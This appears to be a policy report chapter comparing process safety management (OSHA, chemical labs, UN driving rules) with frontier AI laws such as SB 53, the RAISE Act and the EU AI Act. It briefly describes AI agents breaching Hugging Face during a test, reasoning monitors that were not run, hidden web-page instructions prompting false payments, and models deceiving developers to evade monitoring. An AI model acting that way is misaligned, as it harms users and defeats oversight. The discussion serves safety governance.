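Suppose a developer evaluates a model that answers questions about a company's accounts. The model can read files but can't reach the internet, and it passes. Two months later the sales team wants to let it browse the web, send e-mails and pay invoices. Nobody has retrained the model, so the old evaluation still looks valid. A rule like PSM would treat the new tools as a change and require the developer to review them before switching them on.

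The developer follows the order of OSHA's list and starts by consulting employees. A tester remembers that the model once tried to open a folder it had no permission to use, which did no harm at the time. The developer then corrects its file on the model, because the file still lists "no internet access" as a safeguard. The hazard analysis team considers what would happen if a web page contained hidden instructions to pay a false invoice, or if the model e-mailed the accounts to a stranger. The team then repeats the evaluation with the tools switched on.

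The results lead to new operating procedures. A person must approve every payment above $500, and the support team can cut off the model's access to the bank. The developer trains the support team to do this at night as well as during office hours. Because a contractor runs the web browser, the developer also finds out what the contractor records and which of its staff can see the customers' data.

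In the pre-startup review, someone outside the sales team confirms that the product has the same tools and limits as the version the developer evaluated. If customers can raise the $500 limit to $50,000, the developer is selling a different product from the one it evaluated.

After launch, the closest equivalent to mechanical integrity is testing the safeguards. The developer could plant forbidden requests among real ones and count how many its monitor catches. If the monitor misses 5 percent, a test with 60 planted requests has about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one miss. A researcher who wants to see how the model behaves without the monitor needs the equivalent of a hot work permit, which would require an isolated computer and a fixed end time. If the sales team later asks for another tool, the developer repeats the process under management of change.

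In the first month, the model prepares a payment to the wrong supplier and a clerk stops it. The developer should still investigate this near miss, because the next wrong payment might be too small to require a person's approval.

The emergency plan needs a timed drill. OpenAI is a demanding comparison because it can stop the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Stopping the accounting model would not recall a payment it had already made, so the plan should also specify who calls the bank.

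At the next audit, the auditors choose ten tools the developer has added to its models and check whether each tool's review came before its launch. They need to see the models' confidential instructions and test results, and a trade secrets rule like OSHA's would prevent the developer from withholding them.

### Missing codes, quantities and wear limits

OSHA's inspectors can rely on industry codes, but an inspector at an AI developer would often have nothing comparable to apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risks and noted that most AI-specific standards predate these general-purpose systems. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned policymakers that evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits depend on methods that don't yet exist.

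This gap is smaller in computer security, where OpenAI already cites established standards and undergoes outside audits. An inspector could more easily judge how well a developer protects a model from theft than whether the model would deceive its users. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards for frontier AI. Inspectors could then compare a developer's practices against those standards, but developers writing the first standards for their own industry have an obvious reason to make them easy to meet.

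AI also lacks a clear threshold quantity. According to OSHA, PSM covers a process with 1,500 pounds (about 680 kilograms) of chlorine, while the EPA's programme starts at 2,500 pounds. The difference shows that even these limits are partly a matter of choice, but the amount of chlorine is easy to measure. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing power used to train a model. It can also be measured, but it stays the same when a developer gives the model access to a browser and a bank account, even though that access could increase the risk.

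Developers therefore also use capability thresholds, which are more directly related to the danger but harder to apply. One of OpenAI's tiers depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Competent evaluators could easily disagree about what counts as meaningful.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable future AI may become. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, but the proposal did not set an exact threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity would give inspectors a number, but it has the same weakness as computing power, since neither changes when a model is given new tools. OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

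Mechanical integrity is the worst fit, because a model has no counterpart to a pipe's minimum thickness. A model's protection can weaken while the model stays the same, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Campos and colleagues suggest counting how many interactions a month get past the safeguards, which would at least show a trend, but they don't say what number should lead a developer to withdraw the model. They also noted in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a method that could provide strong assurance that a large language model with dangerous capabilities is safe.

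The safeguards around a model are easier to inspect. Before the July break-in, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on the tests involved. OpenAI later found that its current monitor, which it had improved with the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so a developer has a reason to leave some work unmonitored. An inspector could have found the gap in June by comparing a list of running tests with a list of monitored ones, without knowing much about how the models worked.

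## Whether rules built for operations fit research organizations

OSHA wrote its fourteen elements for plants that run much the same process every day, while a frontier AI developer spends much of its time building something that didn't exist a year ago. A close counterpart to one of these elements can therefore exist at an AI company and still do little good.

### Organizational practices as evidence

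*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting the burden of proof on AI developers, who would have to show a regulator that their activities keep each major risk below a level the regulator had set. For AI-enabled biological weapons that create a major global security risk, the paper's illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance.

Most of the proof would be technical, such as tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. But Wasil and colleagues also count three organizational practices as evidence: information security, safety culture and the ability to respond to emergencies. A model that behaves well in tests is still dangerous if criminals can steal it, and a company that discovers a sudden danger needs people who can stop the experiment and warn the government.

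They would judge safety culture with a method borrowed from nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of experts to plants to watch staff at work, read documents, conduct interviews and surveys, and examine past decisions. An AI developer might similarly need a high enough score from independent assessors. This assessment would be much closer to what the expert panel did at Boeing than to a review of manuals.

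There is no obvious way for a regulator to combine such a score with a limit of 1 in 100,000, because nobody knows how much a good safety culture reduces the chance of a catastrophe, even in industries with decades of accident records. A bad score would justify distrusting a developer's technical evidence, but a developer with a good score would still need to run any missing tests.

Dietterich (2018) had already made a more general case for transfer in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, arguing that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organization. The term describes organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that do very dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), the idea is attractive partly because such organizations can sometimes stay safe with unreliable equipment,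 provided that people know its limitations and actively manage them. AI developers also work with unreliable equipment, because they can't guarantee how their models will behave.

Some research organizations already work under formal safety systems. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Mark Peters of the research organization Battelle described its rigorous frameworks for industrial, nuclear and biological safety and suggested adapting such frameworks for AI. But rules for handling radiation and disease are easier to write than rules for AI, because scientists have studied those hazards for more than a century.

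Ziosi and colleagues found that emerging safety practices at AI developers often don't match established risk management frameworks and may undermine them. Supporters of transfer can take this as a sign that developers should adopt the older methods, but we would expect the same mismatch if those methods didn't fit AI development.

### Repetition and feedback

A 2022 LessWrong forum post, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, gives the main reason to doubt that these rules fit research organizations. The original research on high-reliability organizations covered a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear aircraft carrier. Each tries to do roughly the same thing repeatedly, and a mistake is likely to cause an accident quickly. Feedback in AI research is much slower. An air traffic controller who puts two aircraft too close together finds out within minutes, but a researcher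 who trains a model with a hidden tendency to deceive may not find out for months, and the next model may have a different fault.

The post's author, who had spent about ten hours on the subject, still thought that tracking failures, auditing current practices and refusing to oversimplify were likely to transfer. Letting the person with the most expertise decide seemed more complicated, because the people who are best at designing AI models may not be good at anticipating how those models could go wrong.

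Hospitals have also tried to copy high-reliability organizations. One report described serious safety events falling to zero over nine years, a result the author found hard to believe. The report defined these events partly as departures from the standard of care, which leaves room for judgement about what to count. Even if the result is real, it is weak evidence about research organizations, because hospitals perform many of the same procedures every day.

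The author suggested that designing new aircraft would be a closer comparison to research than flying them. The FAA's extension of Part 5 to manufacturers should eventually test this.

Critics also worry that procedures borrowed from other industries will become symbolic. If a checklist never catches anything, staff learn to skip it, and skipping it comes to seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger disaster, in which managers had grown used to damaged seals because earlier shuttle flights had survived them. The LessWrong post *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* adds that careful work is annoying and that employees who don't believe in the risk will probably try to get around the rules. This may be a bigger problem at an AI company than at a refinery, where older operators may take the risk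 seriously because they remember a fire.

But symbolic compliance also happens in fairly routine work, like that of the Australian miners who filled in their safety cards at home. Some of an AI developer's work is routine too. Its staff repeatedly grant access to models, answer security alerts and restart failed computers, and they can often see quickly whether they did it properly. Procedures from other industries should fit these tasks reasonably well.

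Rules built for operations fit the study of new models less well, partly because it can be hard to tell whether a change has made a model safer. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside call high-reliability practices useful but "not a panacea". They point out that a more capable model may score better on a safety measure without reducing the overall risk. For example, a model that follows instructions more accurately makes fewer accidental mistakes but may also be more useful to a criminal. Refinery inspectors rarely face this problem, because stronger pipes don't make a refinery's chemicals more dangerous.

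### Laboratories and pilot plants

Chemical regulators have dealt with research for decades. PSM exempts retail facilities, oil and gas well drilling and servicing, and normally unoccupied remote sites, but not research. Coverage depends on how much of a hazardous chemical is in the process. The threshold for chlorine is 1,500 pounds, so a laboratory with one 150-pound cylinder is far below it, but a research site with ten connected cylinders reaches it and must meet all fourteen elements.

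The EPA's parallel rule, by contrast, lets firms exclude from their count any chemicals used in a laboratory under a technically qualified supervisor, but not those in a pilot plant, a small version of a planned factory that engineers build to learn how a process behaves.

Management of change is an awkward fit for a pilot plant, because engineers build one to try out changes. If every new temperature needed a separate safety review, they would get little done. Instead, they can analyse a range of temperatures, pressures and flows in advance, work freely within it, and stop for a review before going outside it. An AI developer could set the same kind of boundary by listing the tools and permissions that always need a review.

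Most laboratories hold too little of any listed chemical for PSM to apply. OSHA's separate laboratory standard, in force since 1990, requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan and appoint someone to help carry it out. The plan covers safe procedures, protective equipment, working fume hoods and training, and must identify operations that need the employer's prior approval. The standard doesn't require anything like PSM's process hazard analysis.

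OSHA's Laboratory Standard applies only to work on a "laboratory scale", which means that one person can easily and safely handle the containers. The work also can't be part of a production process or simulate one, which generally rules out pilot plants.

OSHA requires a documented safety system for research too, but a lighter one where the quantities of chemicals are small, on the reasonable assumption that small quantities usually do less damage. The size of an AI experiment doesn't reliably limit the damage it can do, as the Hugging Face break-in during a test showed. Limiting what a model can access may be a better equivalent of laboratory scale than limiting the size of the experiment.

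### The Texas Tech explosion

In January 2010, two graduate students at Texas Tech University were making a new explosive compound, a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate. Their professors had limited each batch to 100 milligrams. The students wanted one batch large enough for all their tests, so they made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. They believed the compound wouldn't explode while wet. One student was breaking up clumps with a mortar and pestle when the compound detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

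The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2011 that the professors had given the limit only by word of mouth, and that no written rule required the students to consult anyone before making more. The university had learned little from earlier near misses because nobody had properly documented them and shared the lessons. It had modelled its safety plan on OSHA's laboratory standard, which mainly covers exposure to harmful chemicals, so the plan gave too little attention to explosions.

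The board also concluded that existing standards for evaluating hazards were written for industry and didn't fully apply to academic laboratories. It asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance for research. The society's guidance includes what-if analysis, one of the six methods named in PSM, in a form laboratories can use.

Critics of applying operational rules to research can cite the board's conclusion about industrial standards. But process safety management (PSM) is meant to prevent several of the failures in this accident, including the loss of information about near misses and the unreviewed change. Even without fully understanding the new compound, someone could have prevented the accident by asking why the students wanted a hundred times the usual amount.

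One accident can't show how often such a review would work. The Texas Tech accident also doesn't test a mandate, because federal OSHA rules don't cover state universities in Texas and the university had followed the laboratory standard voluntarily.

An AI developer could avoid the same mistake by writing down limits on what researchers may do with a new model and requiring a second person to approve any increase in those limits. An inspector could compare the limits with computer records of past experiments.

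### The UN rules on automated driving

Driving software is the closest precedent for applying a safety management system to AI development. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for systems that can do all the driving under defined conditions. The rules cover both fully driverless cars and cars that drive themselves on a motorway but may hand control back to a person.

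UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, including the European Union's members and Japan. The companion Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, covers similar technical topics but is only a template for national rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the United States, China and Canada take part in the agreement behind No. 26, and that each may decide whether to use the regulation.

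The approach came partly from older industries. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafters working on the audit received the European Union's railway safety management requirements in March 2021. According to the site, carmakers and their suppliers had also proposed evaluating a manufacturer's processes as evidence of its ability to develop and maintain driving software. The European Union set safety management requirements for makers of automated driving systems in 2022.

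#### What the auditors examine

The manufacturer's safety management system must find and control risks during development, production and deployment, and afterwards. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, says the system must also include periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* tells the authority to check that the manufacturer's safety policy covers:

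- its principles and objectives;
- the risks of automated driving throughout the system's life;
- who is responsible for safety and how the company governs it;
- evidence of its commitment to safety;
- how it involves staff in a culture of safety.

A company could write most of this in a week. The evidence of commitment could be stronger if auditors ask for a case where the company gave something up for safety, such as delaying a launch because of a safety finding. The draft guidance also covers the qualifications and experience of people who make decisions affecting safety, which auditors can check by interviewing them.

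According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no specific provisions for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The European Commission has proposed harmonizing the provisions on auditing safety management systems. Until regulators settle these points, two national authorities might examine the same company differently.

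#### How the audit supports the safety case

The manufacturer must also write a safety case, as British offshore operators do, to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must define the conditions the system will operate in, such as road types, speeds and weather. Within those conditions, the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

Suppose a company claims that its software can handle motorways in heavy rain. Its evidence might include a million simulated journeys, a month on a test track and several thousand hours on real roads. The authority can ask for more tests, but it can't repeat all that work. It therefore needs to know whether the company checks its simulator against real rain, whether engineers can report bad results, and who decides that the software is ready. The audit of the safety management system helps answer these questions,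 which helps the authority decide how far to trust the safety case.

After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them, report safety-related events and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. If the cars started braking late in heavy rain, the manufacturer would have to investigate and might have to withdraw its safety claim about rain. An auditor could then see whether the safety management system works in practice.

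This design avoids one weakness of a pure management rule, because the manufacturer needs both a good safety management system and a justification of the particular driving system to get approval. However, the rules set no numerical limit on crashes. At a March 2026 meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative said the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. An authority without capable staff could therefore approve a weak safety case.

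#### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that the new rules should take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30 to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will take effect around January 30, 2027. Countries can also choose not to apply it from that date.

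The drafters submitted a version of the official guidance in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date.

The June vote established the Global Technical Regulation but did not change any country's law. China has said it will base more detailed national rules on the regulation. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it, partly because American vehicle standards must be specific and objective. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency plans to take comments until July 31, 2027.

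The UN rules show that many governments consider a safety management system suitable for companies developing new AI, but not that such a system works, because nobody has yet driven a car approved under Regulation No. 185. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

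### Driving software and general-purpose models

Driving software is easier to regulate than a general-purpose model in several ways.

| | Driving software | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving | Anything from answering letters to finding software flaws |
| Conditions of use | The manufacturer must define them | Users keep finding new ones |
| Standard of comparison | A competent and careful driver | No single human equivalent |
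| Typical serious accident | A collision, which people notice at once | May be hard to recognize or trace to the model |
| Danger before release | Mainly during tests on real roads | During training and testing, even inside the company |

The first two differences matter most for the safety case. A carmaker can keep its software off icy mountain roads until it has evidence about them. A general-purpose developer can limit a model's tools and refuse certain requests, but it can't list everything customers will try to do with the model.

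Driving also gives developers more feedback. The European Commission tested possible measures of crash risk on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, nearly four near-crashes for every crash. The best measure, according to GlobalAutoRegs, was based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. With this measure, a randomly chosen crash scored as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. A developer that wanted a similar measure for a general-purpose model would first have to decide what counts as a near miss when the model is writing code or giving medical advice.

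But the two kinds of AI are becoming more alike. Some newer driving systems use one AI model for everything from recognizing a pedestrian to deciding when to brake. In October 2026 Japan warned that such systems are hard to inspect, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the problems and then considering amendments to the UN rules.

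A software fault can also affect every car in a fleet at once, while a corroded pipe affects only one refinery. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for such software failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A developer whose model serves millions of people would also need such a plan.

The Netherlands has suggested adding an AI management system to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover a model's data, development, testing, changes and monitoring, and the authority wouldn't have to approve the model again after each update. This is practical for software that changes often, but it would make the audit much more important. If auditors overrated a company's procedures, it could retrain its driving model and put a dangerous version on the road that no authority had reviewed.

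## What AI laws already require, and who could inspect it

Governments regulate the developers of general-purpose models, though more lightly than the makers of driving software. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act are all management-based laws. SB 53 has required the largest developers to have a frontier AI framework since January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act will require the same from January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act imposes similar duties on developers whose models are on the European market.

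The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The laws cover developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

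### Three laws on five points

The state columns below come from the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. Much of the European column comes from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff. The powers and fines in that column come from the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

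| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | A framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of the risks from internal use | The same, with a more detailed framework, and a disclosure statement | A framework and a safety report on each model |
| Who receives it | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for internal risks and incidents | The public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
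| Inspection inside the company | None | No section on it, but the office can make rules | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Protection for staff | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | None in the act | No retaliation for reports to the authorities |
| Sanctions | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

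The European column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show its compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

### Promises a company can be fined for breaking

California requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must also follow the framework, and the state can fine it for failing to. This makes a framework better evidence than it was when developers wrote one by choice, because a false or careless promise now carries a legal risk.

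But the law sets no standard for how good the promises must be. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, points out that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but sets no standard for the justification either.

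The group preferred the RAISE Act as it then stood, which barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the rewritten version in March 2026. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the rewrite drops that ban and aligns the act with California's law.

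*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, defends this light approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Supporters of management mandates made much the same argument for chemical plants, but OSHA's standard specifies what a refinery's hazard analysis must cover. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its approach, and a company that can be fined only for breaking its own commitments has good reason to keep them vague.

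### What counts as an incident

California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That wording makes it harder for a developer to postpone the deadline by not concluding that one has occurred. Both states require notice within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

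The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only other qualifying event is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

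The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is not known to have injured anyone, so it would probably qualify only under the rule on deception, and lawyers could dispute whether it does. The state AI laws impose no general duty to report near misses, although near misses are the most useful evidence about a company that hasn't yet had a disaster.

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the report must cover the root cause and the corrective measures. An official who read several reports from one company could see whether the same cause recurred.

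### Who may look inside

SB 53 gives no official the right to enter a developer's offices, question its engineers or test its models. ARI concludes that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law more generously, as one that relies on companies to manage their risks and empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

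The text of the law supports the critics. Officials can read what a company sends them and sue if it is false, but they need outside evidence to find that out. The Carnegie report also acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models.

Outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that California and New York both drafted a requirement for third-party evaluation and later removed it. Developers in those states only have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. Illinois, the third state with such a law, kept the requirement. The EU code also requires outside evaluation, but exempts developers whose model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or who can't find qualified evaluators.

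The EU comes closest to real inspection. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers were due to become enforceable in August 2026. They are aimed at models and documents, and the AI Act doesn't provide for visits to these developers like those under the Seveso rules, where inspectors ask operators what they do when a hose doesn't fit.

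#### Offices with little power or few staff

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models, but neither can require companies to give it access. Britain set up its institute as a research body rather than a regulator. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release, according to CSIS, and an executive order in June 2026 kept such access voluntary. A company that disliked the results could stop cooperating. Testing a model also reveals little about whether a company's managers listen to their staff.

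On June 12, 2026, the US government used an export control directive to stop people who aren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Such a directive can keep a dangerous model away from some users, but officials can issue one without finding out how the company manages its hazards.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services, better known for its work on fires and earthquakes, to review developers' incident reports. The office has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report before joining. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The law gives none of them broad power to write new rules.

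New York's office does have that power, and large developers will pay its costs, as operators of British chemical sites pay for their inspectors. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office was tiny in September, as that title suggests. By November it had opened registration for developers, and the state's attorney general had created a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

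New York's registration rule bars large developers from building, releasing or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, whereas a charter airline's declaration to the FAA at least states that a safety system exists.

New York could use its rulemaking power to ask for much more, perhaps including access to records and staff. How far it can go is uncertain, partly because a December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws.

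### Staff who speak up

An authority without inspectors needs employees to report problems. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. Kodama and Chen add that California's general whistleblower law protects every employee in the state who reports a violation, which can include a breach of the company's own framework.

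Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send each person who uses it monthly updates on what has happened, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These protections are strong on paper. There is no inspector, but the monthly updates would give one a dated record of how managers responded.

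New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it became law. In Europe, companies that have signed the code promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Employees with contracts under EU law were also due to gain enforceable protection in August 2026, and the AI Office has an online tool for their reports.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

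On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said its investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

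An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to be able to protect secrets, and a researcher who mishandled them could sincerely believe that the real reason was something else. To help settle this, an inspector with legal powers could ask exactly what the researchers shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated other people who broke it, but SB 53 doesn't provide such an inspector.

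Whichever account is true, the case also shows a gap in the law. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators, and the EU code's promise covers reports to authorities. An employee who tells one of OpenAI's embedded assessors something embarrassing to the company may have to rely on the protocols for such conversations, which OpenAI helped write.

Colleagues' fear matters even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because frightened staff report less, as happened at the Australian mines. OpenAI could show that staff still speak up by publishing how many concerns they raised before and after October, and how many of those changed a decision.

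### Fines and California's lawsuit

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about six times what OSHA can charge for a willful violation, but it is small relative to the size of frontier AI developers. The provision covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so the fine is at most about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. A Californian court could find many violations at once, as OSHA did at Texas City, so the difference between the Californian and European fines may be smaller in practice.

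Smaller frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report incidents, but both state laws set fines only for large developers. Neither law expressly gives officials the power to halt the use of a model.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

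In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, which SB 53 doesn't provide for. The case could therefore produce the most detailed account yet of how a frontier AI developer managed a hazard. But that account would come after the accident, and a settlement might keep much of the evidence private.

### The proposals in Congress

None of the proposed federal laws has passed. The table covers the three bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares, and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October. The Next Web described that draft's main provisions.

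| Proposal | Who evaluates | Approval before release | Can the government block a model? | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | No | Yes | House bill without a Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes | Yes | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | No licence, but models must meet government standards | Yes | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
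| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | No | Only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Draft that Anthropic said it would reword |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to inspecting what companies do in practice. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, so they could examine models that never go on sale, like the one mainly responsible for the July break-in. An approval required only for release, as in the MONITOR Act, could miss such a model. Evaluators who worked inside a company every day would also see things that documents don't record, much as Norway's specialists do in offshore operators' control rooms, but they might grow too friendly with the people they check.

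Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

Anthropic's draft would put the government in roughly OSHA's position. The government would have to go to court, which would protect a company from an official's mistake but make the power hard to use against a developer whose only visible fault was poor management. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that the wording on this was not precise enough.

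Support in Congress is uncertain. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties in July and would have set uniform national standards. Its Republican lead is not formally a sponsor of the revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline of their bill on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

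None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

#### Auditors by December 31

The White House has relied on voluntary promises in the meantime. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on September 29. The accord calls for internal controls and independent audits, but the headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, suggests that it isn't legally binding.

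The companies have since agreed to each form an internal safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for technical controls should be in place a month later, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

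The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire them before the internal standards are required to exist, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. They could still usefully ask who can stop a training run and when someone last did.

### Which parts of a safety management system are missing

Aviation's four components help show what these laws leave out. The laws cover the first component, policy, fairly well, since a large developer has to publish its framework and keep it up to date. They cover risk management in outline. A developer has to set thresholds, assess its models against them and apply safeguards, and a substantially modified model needs a new report. But in the state laws the developer decides what counts as a substantial modification, and nothing requires it to consult the staff who work with the model.

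The requirements for assurance are much weaker. California and New York require a developer to review its framework every year and describe the governance practices meant to ensure that people follow it. Unlike OSHA's standard, neither state's law requires an audit of whether people follow the framework. The EU code goes further than the states and calls for root cause analysis after serious incidents, adequate resources for the people who manage risk, and room for staff to challenge decisions.

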